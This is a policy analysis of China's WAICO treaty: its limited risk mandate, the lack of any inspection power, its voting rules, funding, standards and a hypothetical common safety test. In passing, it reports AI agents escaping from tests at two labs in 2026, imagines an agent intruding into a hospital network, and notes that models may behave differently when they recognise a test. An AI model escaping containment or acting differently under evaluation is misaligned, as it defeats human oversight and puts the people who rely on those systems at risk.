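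The other three purposes each have functions that clearly serve them. The matching platform, capacity building and open-source work widen access to AI, while scientific cooperation and the alignment of policies expand international cooperation. None of the functions Magliveras describes is explicitly about risk. Aligning governance rules comes closest, because the rules could be safety rules, and capacity building could help if the trainees were safety regulators. In both cases, risk would be one of many possible subjects, and members would choose whether to take it up.

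Suppose that, once the agreement was in force, a company in a WAICO member state had an accident like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests. Members could put the incident on the Council's agenda and invite the government concerned to explain it. The Secretariat could write general advice on containing such tests, and WAICO could offer training in how to do it. All of this would plausibly fall within WAICO's risk-related purpose, and some of it might prevent the next accident.

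If the government replied that it had dealt with the matter, however, WAICO's staff would have no right to see the company's logs, interview its engineers or even demand a written account. WAICO has no legal relationship with any company like the one that the AI Act gives the European Commission. As the text stands, the risk purpose gives members a reason to discuss frontier risk but no means of investigating it. They could try to establish such a relationship later, either by amending the treaty or by arguing that the purpose carries implied powers.

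### Civilian AI only

Magliveras reports that Article 3 expressly confines WAICO to the civilian domain of AI. Article 2 has no such limit, so on paper the goal of addressing AI risks extends to every kind of AI, but the organization may act on it only for civilian AI.

The restriction clearly leaves out autonomous weapons, software that selects targets and the use of AI in nuclear command. It presumably also leaves out hacking tools that armed forces build for their own operations. The UN restricts its scientific panel in the same way, and the General Assembly has dealt with military AI in separate resolutions. Governments guard military secrets more closely than commercial ones, and several of WAICO's founders might not have joined a body that could ask about their armies.

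General-purpose models make the boundary hard to draw. The same model can summarize patient records for a hospital and intelligence reports for an air force. If the boundary depends on use, WAICO's field covers the model only when the hospital uses it. If it depends on who built the model or paid for it, a commercial model might count as civilian everywhere. Magliveras mentions no definition that would settle this. Use is also an awkward test for models still in training, because they have no users yet, and people worried about loss of control would want to know about those models.

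Magliveras mentions no procedure for deciding disputed cases either. A government could exclude a project from discussion by declaring it military, and WAICO's staff would have no right to check that claim. Under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, a suspicion of military use gives IAEA inspectors a reason to investigate further.

Frontier developers sell mainly to civilians, so most of the industry remains within WAICO's scope despite this restriction. The restriction would matter a great deal if governments moved the most capable systems into defence programmes. A system that escaped from a military laboratory could damage hospitals and banks in other countries, and on a strict reading of the agreement, WAICO's members could discuss the damage but not the system that caused it.

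### Looking for an oversight clause

Treaties that provide for oversight usually say that states shall report, that a committee shall review or evaluate, that experts may inspect, or that the members shall decide whether a party has complied. None of those verbs appears in Magliveras's description of the agreement, nor do "monitor", "verify" or "audit", and he mentions no procedure for disputes. The word "assessment" appears once, in "scale of assessment", the formula for dividing the budget among members.

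This doesn't prove that the treaty lacks such words. Magliveras discusses Articles 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 15 and 17, but not Articles 1, 4, 8, 11 to 14 or 16, and he never says that the agreement has no reporting or inspection clause. Treaties of this kind usually have articles on legal status, staff immunities, amendments and the settlement of disputes, and some of the articles he skips probably cover those subjects.

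Some of the missing words could appear there without creating any oversight. Secretariats commonly write an annual report for their members, but then the organization is reporting to them. A dispute clause normally covers disagreements about what the treaty means, and often commits the parties only to consult each other. Even binding arbitration would help only if a member had broken an obligation. If the main obligation is to pay the annual contribution, arbitrators would have little to decide about frontier AI.

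The articles that Magliveras does not mention are unlikely to include a real inspection clause. His central interest is whether China can use WAICO to set the world's rules for AI, and a right to inspect developers would have been his best evidence that it can. Magliveras, a lawyer, even explains how the Universal Postal Union sorts its members into contribution classes, a system that WAICO borrows for its budget, so he is unlikely to have left out a power to enter laboratories.

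Other accounts also suggest that the agreement doesn't set up a system of oversight. SESEC describes the organs, observers, working groups and principles, and mentions no reporting or inspection. Xinhua lists the agreement's contents as purposes, basic principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. The list ends with a Chinese word close to "and so on", so it isn't complete, but Xinhua would probably have named a system of oversight if the agreement had one.

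The principles do not suggest intrusive powers either. SESEC lists respect for national sovereignty and civilizational diversity among them, and Xinhua reports that members will act on sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation. A government that refused an inspector would certainly cite these principles, but they do not by themselves rule out inspections. The IAEA's Statute also rests on the sovereign equality of its members and requires the agency to observe the sovereign rights of states, yet its inspectors enter nuclear plants because states have agreed to let them in. WAICO's members could give similar consent under their own principles, but so far they have not.

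### How the official summaries compare

Official summaries of the agreement differ in ways that could mislead someone who read only one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the strongest wording. In its English statement on the signing, WAICO aims to "ensure" the healthy and orderly development of AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. An organization that had to ensure safety would need a way to check it. Magliveras's version uses the weaker verbs "address" and "promote" for safety, and none of the functions in it matches "ensure". The ministry's statement describes an aim, so the difference is probably one of emphasis or translation.

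The RCC, the regional communications body, makes WAICO sound more like a standards organization. The functions it lists are harmonizing technical standards, ensuring that systems work together and supporting open source. It leaves out capacity building, the matching platform and the UN. It includes the objective of promoting safe and trustworthy AI but omits that of responding collectively to risks. This selection fits the RCC's work on communications and doesn't show that WAICO puts standards first.

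China's own account, which Xinhua attributes to unnamed "relevant parties", gives priority to capacity building. The other two areas of work are practical cooperation through the matching platform and support for the UN, including its development goals. Risk is not among the three, and policy consensus and best practices appear only as groundwork for the platform. SESEC lists the same three priorities in very similar terms, so it probably drew on the same briefing and does not count as separate confirmation. Blablová takes a compatible view in the CEIAS collection, arguing that people who see WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body may be starting from the wrong premise, since governance and standards are only one of its pillars.

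Xinhua's report also includes an assurance missing from the other summaries. It describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says that joining will not affect members' work with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. This wording leaves room for necessary constraints, and nobody has explained who would decide which constraints are necessary. But it seems meant to reassure governments that feared they were joining a regulator. If a member proposed inspections, any government that opposed them could cite the assurance to Beijing.

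## Who decides, who is bound and who is outside

Any proposal to inspect AI developers would have to go through the Council. Article 5 of the founding agreement gives WAICO only two organs, and Article 6 has the Council make the decisions. Every member state appears to have a seat on the Council. The Secretariat carries out the decisions, according to SESEC.

This arrangement probably gives the staff little power to act on their own. The IAEA's Director General must pass inspectors' findings to the Board, and the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring a threat to peace before the Security Council without a government's request. No published account of WAICO's agreement describes a comparable power for its staff. If the Secretariat learned that a large AI company had hidden a dangerous accident, it would probably have to persuade a member state to raise the matter, and the company's home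 government would have the most reason to object.

The Council elects its Chairperson at an annual plenary session, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". This suggests that the post will move between regions, so the chair need not be Chinese. A chair with strong powers, such as setting the agenda, could have considerable influence, but Magliveras finds no details about the Chairperson's authority.

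He also reports that the Council makes decisions at plenary sessions. A body that met only once a year would be too slow for an emergency, since an AI agent that escapes from a test can reach other organizations' computers within hours. The IAEA's Board ordinarily meets five times a year and can hold extra sessions, which WAICO's rules of procedure could also allow.

### Consensus first, then two-thirds

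Under Article 7, the Council can decide only when at least two-thirds of all member states attend. It seeks consensus, which in diplomatic practice means that no member formally objects. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. Magliveras does not say who judges whether every effort has been exhausted. A member that wanted to stall could keep asking for more talks, at least until the rules of procedure settle who makes that judgment.

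The arithmetic below assumes one vote per member. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024), in *Voting rights in treaties*, note that this is typical of treaties, though often unstated, and Magliveras mentions no weighting of votes. Two-thirds of 29 members is 19.33, so 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, two-thirds of 20 is 13.33, so a decision needs 14 votes.

| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes | "No" votes that block a decision if every member votes |
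|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Only states that have completed their approval count as members, so the last two rows will apply only if all the signatories follow through.

Magliveras gives lower figures, writing that any 13 of 29 members could carry a decision. But 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds. Thirteen would be enough if one of the 20 abstained and abstentions did not count as votes. The UN General Assembly's rules treat abstaining members as not voting, and WAICO's rules, once they exist, may well do the same. In that case, if 20 members attended and eight abstained, eight of the remaining 12 votes would be enough.

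The same correction applies to his other example. With three members, the quorum is two, and he says a single vote in favour could then carry a decision. Two-thirds of two is 1.33, so both members would have to agree unless one abstained.

WAICO could realistically have only three members in its first months, since the agreement is probably one approval short of taking effect. Any two of them could then hold a valid meeting and adopt the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and a budget. Even if the third voted against, the other two would have exactly the two-thirds majority they need. States that joined later would inherit those rules, although they could change them once they had the votes. Magliveras fears that WAICO would become a bilateral arrangement in this situation. That risk seems real in the opening months but smaller afterwards, because each new member raises the quorum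 and reduces the founders' share of the vote.

No state, including China, has a formal veto under this system. If all 38 signatories joined and voted, the other members could adopt a decision over China's objection with 26 votes. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Guangming Daily, presents WAICO as an institutional channel for developing countries to take part in AI governance. Equal votes would support that description. But China, the host country, drafted most of the plans, and many members hope for Chinese technology and training, so they may be reluctant to outvote it on anything it cares about.

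### What a decision obliges a member to do

Winning a vote matters for oversight only if members must act on the result. An international organization's decisions on its own affairs, such as the budget or new members, usually bind its members because it could hardly function otherwise. Its decisions about what governments do at home usually bind them only if the treaty says so. Under the UN Charter, members must carry out the Security Council's decisions (Article 25) and pay the contributions that the General Assembly sets, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are only recommendations.

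Magliveras reports no clause in the WAICO agreement like Article 25. A lawyer could still argue that the Council's decisions bind members, because the agreement calls it a decision-making body and lets it act by majority. Recommendations alone would not require so formal a procedure, but many bodies vote formally on non-binding texts.

The two-thirds majority rule also counts against reading WAICO's decisions as binding. With 38 members, a decision could pass over 12 objections, so if decisions were binding, a government could be bound by a safety rule it had voted against. States that founded an organization on sovereign equality and consultation would probably have wanted a way out. ICAO's Council also adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, but a state may depart from them if it gives notice. WAICO's agreement has no known opt-out of this kind, which makes it more likely that its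 founders saw decisions about national policy as recommendations.

A member that ignored such a decision would face very few consequences. Suppose the Council voted that every member should require AI companies to report serious accidents, and one government passed no such law. The Council could discuss the subject again at its next session, and other governments could complain. Magliveras mentions no suspension, expulsion or loss of votes. He describes no penalty even for unpaid contributions, the one clear obligation, whereas a UN member that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote in the General Assembly.

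As a last resort under general treaty law, if a state seriously violates a treaty among many parties, the others can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty in their relations with it. For WAICO, they would have to show that the state had broken the agreement itself, and ignoring a recommendation would not qualify. The remedy would also shrink the organization without producing any information about the company.

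### Money from members, companies and paid projects

Article 9 lets WAICO draw on an unusually wide range of funding sources. Members pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council sets, starting from each state's contribution class at the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The Union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. Non-member governments, international organizations, corporations and individuals may also contribute.

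Corporate funding could create a conflict of interest for WAICO if it one day judges AI companies. A developer could pay for a training centre and later ask WAICO to recommend its models to health ministries. Under Article 9, the Council must approve corporate contributions, and they may not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" WAICO's purposes, objectives or functions. That restriction would probably rule out a gift made on condition that WAICO never criticize a company's models, since promoting safe AI is one of its purposes. It would allow a gift with no conditions, even if staff became less willing to criticize the donor. The European Commission addresses this problem more directly by checking its outside evaluators for ties to developers.

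WAICO may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean WAICO could sell services to members, non-members or other organizations. A ministry could pay it to test a chatbot before buying one. Such work could become a useful source of expertise on AI safety, but a paying client would choose the model and the questions, and could keep an embarrassing result to itself.

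The size of the budget is unknown, and much of the relevant money may never pass through it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), Xi Jinping promised that China would fund 5,000 AI research projects over five years, along with training programmes and cooperation centres for developing countries. If Beijing pays for this work directly, it decides who benefits, and the Council has little to offer or withhold.

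### Joining, starting and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria. The Council approves applications and could reject one, but an applicant does not have to show that it regulates AI companies or has any officials who could. FATF, by contrast, examines a country's laws before admitting it. Open admission suits an organization that aims to spread access to AI, but it also means that WAICO sets no conditions at the point when governments are usually most willing to accept them.

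According to SESEC, the Council may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations, so the United States or the EU could attend without joining. Observers normally have no substantive obligations, so they would share information only if they chose to.

WAICO's agreement enters into force after three ratifications under Article 15, and they can come from any signatories. The IAEA's Statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. An agency that would handle nuclear material made little sense without the countries that had it. WAICO can start work without most of its signatories, and without the United States and its leading AI companies. That suits training courses, which a small group can start and others can join later, but an inspectorate that began this way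 would have few developers to inspect.

A member may leave under Article 17 by giving at least one year's written notice. After leaving, it remains bound by the obligations it already had, such as unpaid contributions. The clause is fairly ordinary, though the notice period is longer than the three months that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. WAICO currently has no power to investigate, but if it acquired one, a year might give it time to finish an inquiry before a member left.

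### Which developers the members could reach

A treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it, and WAICO has no direct authority over companies. It could therefore learn about a developer's work only through a member state, usually the one where the developer has its headquarters, data centres or customers.

The United States, home to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has not signed. France, where Mistral AI is based, and the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, are also missing from SESEC's list of 37 signatories. The 38th signatory remains unidentified, but nothing suggests that it is any of these three countries.

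Nearly all of WAICO's frontier developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Chinese companies are a serious part of the frontier. American companies have released stronger models since then. Russian companies such as Sberbank and Yandex build their own models, but these are well behind the leaders. Most member states have limited technological capabilities, according to SESEC.

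China's membership does not make the Chinese companies transparent to other members either. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to register many of their services with the national internet regulator and submit security assessments. The Chinese government therefore holds information that would be useful for oversight, but nothing in the known text of the agreement requires it to share any of it with the Secretariat, even though the Secretariat would be in China. The Council could ask for the information, and China could decide how much to share.

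Other members have some power over foreign technology companies through the data centres on their territory. Malaysia, one of the signatories on SESEC's list, hosts many of Southeast Asia's newest data centres, and foreign technology companies rent or build capacity there. A government can impose conditions on a data centre in its territory no matter who uses the computers inside. For example, it could require the operator to report very large training runs. Malaysia could do this under its own law, without WAICO. But a government that depends on foreign investment in data centres may hesitate to ask for much.

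The United States seems unlikely to join soon. At a UN dialogue on AI in July, it argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good, according to TNW, citing Reuters. Few large American technology companies attended the Shanghai conference where Xi announced the organization. American officials might still discuss AI risk with China, but they have done so in other forums.

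### The separate channel between Washington and Beijing

Two months after the signing in Shanghai, Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed between themselves to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

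The White House and China's State Council describe their AI talks slightly differently in the statements quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The State Council called them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue and promised the exchange "in November". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term.

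Neither statement defines an incident, names the officials who would answer a call or sets a deadline for making one. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing, but the published wording would not require it to. The channel is therefore like the voluntary hotline described earlier, and it gives neither side a right to check what the other tells it. It could still prevent a great deal of harm, because a government that is warned early can disconnect its systems, and one that hears an explanation is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

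According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. The two presidents reportedly planned to meet twice more before the end of the year.

They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement.

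The November talks therefore added statements of principle, one of them unwritten, to the September channel. A promise about military decisions would cover a subject that WAICO's agreement excludes. On frontier AI in general, the two governments with jurisdiction over most of the leading developers are talking to each other directly. Neither of their September statements, as quoted, gives WAICO a role in the dialogue or a right to hear about incidents. If an American model caused an accident in Kenya or Brazil, the government there would have to ask Washington directly.

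### Pressure from users and buyers

A body without the leading developers could still have influence as a group of customers. SESEC cites a Chinese research centre's estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's population. The populations of the states on its list add up to closer to 40%, with China accounting for more than two-fifths of that, but this is still a very large group of future users. Companies that want to sell to hospitals, schools and ministries in Indonesia, Brazil or South Africa have a reason to meet those governments' conditions, even if their home governments have signed nothing.

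UN agencies and other large buyers of medicines for poor countries rely on the list of products approved by the World Health Organization's prequalification programme. Manufacturers voluntarily hand over their data and let inspectors into their factories because approval gives them access to these buyers. WAICO's members could use the platform that matches buyers with suppliers in a similar way, by agreeing to buy AI only from companies that had submitted a model to a common safety test and published the result. Each government would apply the condition under its own procurement law, so the Council would not need a power to bind anyone.

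Pressure from members would probably work best on Chinese companies. The Chinese government wants WAICO to succeed, and developing countries are an important audience for Chinese models. A public complaint from 20 members that a popular Chinese model was unsafe would embarrass Beijing in an organization it created. If the model was open, members could gather the evidence themselves, but a ministry's refusal to buy it would not stop local firms from using it.

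American companies would have less to fear from members refusing to buy. The companies' own restrictions and US sanctions already keep their leading services out of China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, so those members have no purchases to withhold. Many other members are poor, and their populations are worth much less to a developer than their size suggests if few people can pay. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have more bargaining power, but they would have to refuse good models together, and each would have a reason to buy anyway. Medicine makers accept factory inspections partly because donors pay for large orders of approved drugs, but WAICO's members have no shared purchasing fund.

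Buyers also have a say only over products. If a company trains a dangerous model and tests it internally for months before release, buyers have no product to refuse during that time. Customers in Jakarta could ask for a safety report on the company's existing products, and a worried developer might provide one, but the customers would have no obvious way to learn that the unreleased model existed.

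## How standards, training and technology sharing can shape conduct

A company may follow a rule even when the organization that wrote it can't check compliance. Phone makers follow the Wi-Fi standard because a phone that departs from it can't connect to other people's routers. Safety standards rarely come with such a built-in incentive. A developer that skips a safety test saves time and money, and most customers will notice no difference in the model, so someone has to give the developer a reason to run the test.

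WAICO's planned work is mostly standards, training and technology sharing. This work can influence frontier developers only to the extent that governments or buyers give them a reason to change their conduct, or they have reasons of their own.

### Who writes AI standards

A technical standard sets out agreed characteristics for a product or process, for repeated use. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Some AI standards define terms or ways to measure performance, while others cover how a company is run. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires a company that adopts it to assess the risks of its AI systems and assign responsibility for them. An auditor can certify the company without testing whether any particular model is safe.

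ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish that standard through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, though engineers from companies do much of the drafting. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons.

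The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, also writes AI standards. Its members are governments, but companies can join the technical work. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from a Fudan University research centre, says some of ITU's recent standards came from a Chinese state research institute. These standards cover platforms for large models, code generation, and systems that look up documents before answering. ITU says it has a standing partnership with ISO and IEC to align their work. National bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also write guidance, which companies in other countries often use.

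Developing countries have little part in setting AI standards. The *Global Artificial Intelligence Standards Development Report* (2025), published by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organization, lists their absence among the main challenges in AI standardization. WAICO could change that without publishing a standard, by having its members vote together on ISO drafts. If 50 countries voted on a draft, 13 votes against would stop it, and 29 states signed WAICO's agreement on the first day. But many of the smaller signatories don't take part in the AI committee, and they would need engineers who could write the technical reasons for a vote against.

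To align their standards, WAICO members would first compare the ones they already have. They could then adopt a single standard, accept each other's different standards as equivalent, or accept only each other's test results. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) records that the July 2026 conference favoured mutual recognition of standards as a way to lower the cost of cooperation. Mutual recognition saves sellers money, but it also means that a model approved under the loosest standard in the group can be sold throughout the group.

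It is less clear that WAICO will write standards itself. In July 2025 the Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, Xinhua listed capacity building first among WAICO's three priorities and did not mention standards. As China Daily summarizes it, the 2025 Action Plan favours coordination among existing standards bodies over new systems to replace the old ones. This suggests that members would agree on positions and take them to ISO and the ITU. China has by far the most AI engineers in the group, so it would probably write most of the first drafts.

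### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

A government can make a standard compulsory by copying it into a regulation or citing it there. If the regulation cites a dated edition, later revisions have no legal effect until the government updates the regulation. If it gives no date, each revision applies automatically, so the committee that revises the standard can change companies' legal duties without a vote in parliament. A WAICO member could give the organization's experts this influence, and could take it back by amending its own law.

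Procurement is quicker, because a health ministry can write the standard into a tender and any company that wants the contract has to comply. The requirement binds only the bidders, but in a country where the state runs most hospitals and schools, they may include every large supplier.

Regulators let companies declare their own compliance for many low-risk products, but for riskier ones they usually want a report from an independent laboratory. A national accreditation body first examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, commonly against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation bodies in different countries have agreements to accept one another's decisions, so a report from one country can be valid in another.

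Product certification works well for kettles, which don't change after they leave the factory. But a developer can update an AI model the day after a laboratory certifies it, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. AI certification therefore needs a rule about which changes require a new test.

Finally, a regulator has to act when a product fails or a certificate turns out to be false. The organization that wrote the standard has no part in this step and may never hear about the problem.

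### The weight of an "international" standard at the WTO

Trade law gives governments a further reason to use some standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers compulsory rules for products. Article 2.4 requires WTO members to base these rules on relevant international standards where they exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. Under Article 2.5, a rule that has such an aim and follows an international standard is presumed, unless shown otherwise, not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A small country is therefore fairly safe from complaints if it copies an international standard, but it may have to defend a rule it writes itself.

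WAICO's standards would be much more useful to its members if they counted as international under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The agreement does not list approved standards bodies, but in 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on what makes a standard international, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Mexico relied on a standard from a regional dolphin conservation agreement, which new countries could join only if the existing parties decided by consensus to invite them. The Appellate Body held that the regional agreement was not open to all WTO members, so its standard was not international. It also held that a standards body must have "recognized activities in standardization", although writing standards need not be its main job.

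WAICO is more open than the dolphin agreement. Magliveras reports that any state may apply, but that the Council approves applications. If approval is a formality, WAICO probably meets the openness test. If the Council rejected a country for political reasons, that country would cite the tuna case. Taiwan, for example, has its own seat at the WTO but would almost certainly not get one at WAICO. However, Taiwan has no seat at ISO or the ITU either, and governments still treat those bodies' standards as international, so this objection may not count for much.

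Recognition is the harder part, and WAICO would not qualify today because it has published no standards and its founding agreement is not yet in force. Magliveras notes that the Council may create subsidiary bodies, which could include a standards committee. The committee would have a better claim to recognition if it followed the principles that WTO members adopted in 2000, which include transparency, consensus and not duplicating other international bodies' work. The absence of the United States and the EU would weaken that claim. Members that want this protection soon would do better to take their draft standards to ISO or the ITU.

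Even full recognition would cover only part of the AI market. The agreement applies to goods, so it covers AI inside a car or a medical scanner, but it does not cover government purchases for official use. An online chatbot is more likely to count as a service, and the WTO's rules on services give international standards less weight. Some WAICO signatories, such as Iran and Belarus, are not WTO members. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the result by appealing.

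### A common safety test, step by step

Suppose Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya want to know how much a general-purpose model helps someone break into a computer network. Through WAICO they agree on a set of tasks, a scoring method and a maximum acceptable score. Each government then requires a certificate before a company may sell a model to public bodies.

| Step | Who does it | Who sees the results | Who can act on a failure |
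|---|---|---|---|
| Write and approve the test | Members' experts and the Council | No results yet | Nobody |
| Make it compulsory | Each national government | No results yet | Nobody |
| Run it | An accredited laboratory, which the developer pays | The laboratory and the developer | The laboratory can refuse a certificate |
| Check the certificate | The national regulator | The regulator, if the law lets it demand the full report | The regulator, with a fine or a sales ban |
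| Accept it in another member state | That state's regulator | Perhaps only the certificate | That regulator, inside its own territory |
| Revise the test | Members' experts and the Council | Only the scores that others choose to share | Nobody |

WAICO has no right to see test results at any step. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to keep a customer's information confidential unless the law requires disclosure. A developer whose model failed in Jakarta could fix the problem and try again, or withdraw and apply in Nairobi without disclosing the failure. To prevent that, each government would have to order laboratories to report failures, and the three regulators would have to agree to share the reports.

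Governments would also need to trust each other's laboratories, since developers would have an incentive to choose the most lenient one. In other industries, an organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. WAICO's Secretariat could usefully do this by giving every laboratory the same model to test. This would assess the laboratories without requiring any authority over developers.

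Suppose a Chinese developer gets its certificate from a Chinese laboratory and Kenya accepts it. Kenya would be relying on a check done in the developer's home country. It could repeat the test if it had the staff and computers. With a closed model, it would also need the developer to provide access, and it would have trouble confirming that the version it tested was the one on sale.

Despite these gaps, such a test would probably change what some companies sell. A developer that wanted public contracts in all three countries would have good reason to make its model refuse requests for help with hacking. The test would do much less to prevent loss of control, because a capable model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and a company that uses a model only internally has no product to certify.

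### Training places, matching and open models

The concrete offers so far come from China, not WAICO. In his speech on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather warning system. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarizes the speech in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports the same pledges, so the figure of 5,000 research projects in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East looks like a mistaken version of the training pledge.

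China has promised 5,000 training places over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight per country if China divided them evenly among roughly 130 developing countries. Yao describes an earlier workshop, held in Shanghai in October 2025, with 38 participants from 21 countries. China would need about 130 workshops of that size to fill 5,000 places. Huawei alone has agreed to train 20,000 young people in Peru.

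Training can still influence policy, because a few dozen officials may write most of a small country's AI rules. The October workshop covered governance, ethics, industrial uses and education, and included visits to companies. An official who attended might go home with a Chinese template for a national law. Yao's list of subjects does not include model testing, a skill a country would need to run the common test above. The same report recommends that developing countries get shared tools, prompt warnings about threats and training in safety assessment. If WAICO adopted only one of the report's ideas, this recommendation would be a good choice for reducing frontier risk.

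The matching platform is still only a plan. Xinhua's outline describes it as a way to combine members' strengths, but does not specify who may list a product or on what conditions. If the platform required suppliers to pass a safety test before listing, they could easily avoid the rule by approaching a ministry directly, because members remain free to work with third parties.

China's economic planning agency published another plan on the day of Xi's speech. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight initiatives, which include access to computing power, open-source sharing, training, rules and standards, and cooperation on safety governance. The plan doesn't mention WAICO, but Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list" in *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026).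 If so, a Chinese ministry has drafted much of the agenda that the Council is supposed to set.

Open-source cooperation is furthest along, because companies began it without WAICO. Yao reports that by February 2026 Alibaba had released more than 400 models in its Qwen series, and that other developers had built over 200,000 models from them. A team in Uganda used Qwen to make Sunflower, which handles 31 Ugandan languages. Laos developed a national model, trained on Lao text, through a joint centre with China.

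### Does access give the provider leverage?

A country that runs its hospitals and tax office on foreign AI has reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. Yao makes this argument at length, mostly about Western companies, but the same logic applies to Chinese ones. Countries that adopt one supplier's chips, cloud services and models early find it expensive to switch, because they must move their data, renegotiate contracts and retrain staff. The supplier, or its government, can then raise prices, restrict access or ask for political favours.

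The usual reply is that open models remove this leverage. In an article relayed by China Daily in October 2026, a Kenyan scholar calls technological openness the antidote to "digital colonialism". According to the article, Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times and account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Download counts are a poor measure of dependence, since one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times. The better evidence is that a provider cannot recall a model already on someone else's computer. Users can also switch models, as Singapore's national AI programme did when it replaced Meta's Llama with Qwen as the base for its Southeast Asian language model.

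Downloadable models only partly reduce dependence on a supplier, because a ministry still needs chips to run them and engineers to maintain them. According to Yao, Malaysia's "sovereign" AI system runs DeepSeek's open models on Chinese chips, and a Cambodian company built its sovereign cloud on Huawei's technology. Switching models there may take weeks, but replacing the hardware could take years and a large budget.

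The supply of open models isn't guaranteed either. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China mentions speculation that Chinese companies won't be able to keep releasing their best models openly, partly because training them costs so much. The Chair's Statement in July encouraged open-source work but also called for respecting "the independent choices of enterprises", so a company could stop at any time. Countries would then keep the models already released but have to pay for newer ones.

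Open models therefore weaken a provider's control over the AI that a country already uses, but do less to weaken its control over computing power or future models. China could in principle use this remaining leverage for safety, for example by offering cheap computing power only to governments that required companies to report dangerous failures. But this would go against its stated policy. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Guo called for respect for every country's digital sovereignty and its right to choose its own path. Yao advises China not to make any particular system of regulation a condition of technical help.

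That restraint protects poorer countries from pressure, but it also means nobody is using access to bargain for safety rules. Even if aid came with conditions, they would bind the governments that receive the technology. Most of the developers whose unreleased models cause the greatest concern are in the United States and China, which do not need WAICO's help to get computing power.

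## What China's proposals say about frontier risk

Since 2023, China has called for international work on AI safety, including risk testing, warnings about threats and emergency response. None of the proposals below assigns that work to WAICO. Most don't specify who should do it, and the others name the UN, standards bodies, companies or national governments.

If Beijing meant the organization to deal with frontier risk, the first signs would probably be in its own documents.

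### The Initiative of 2023

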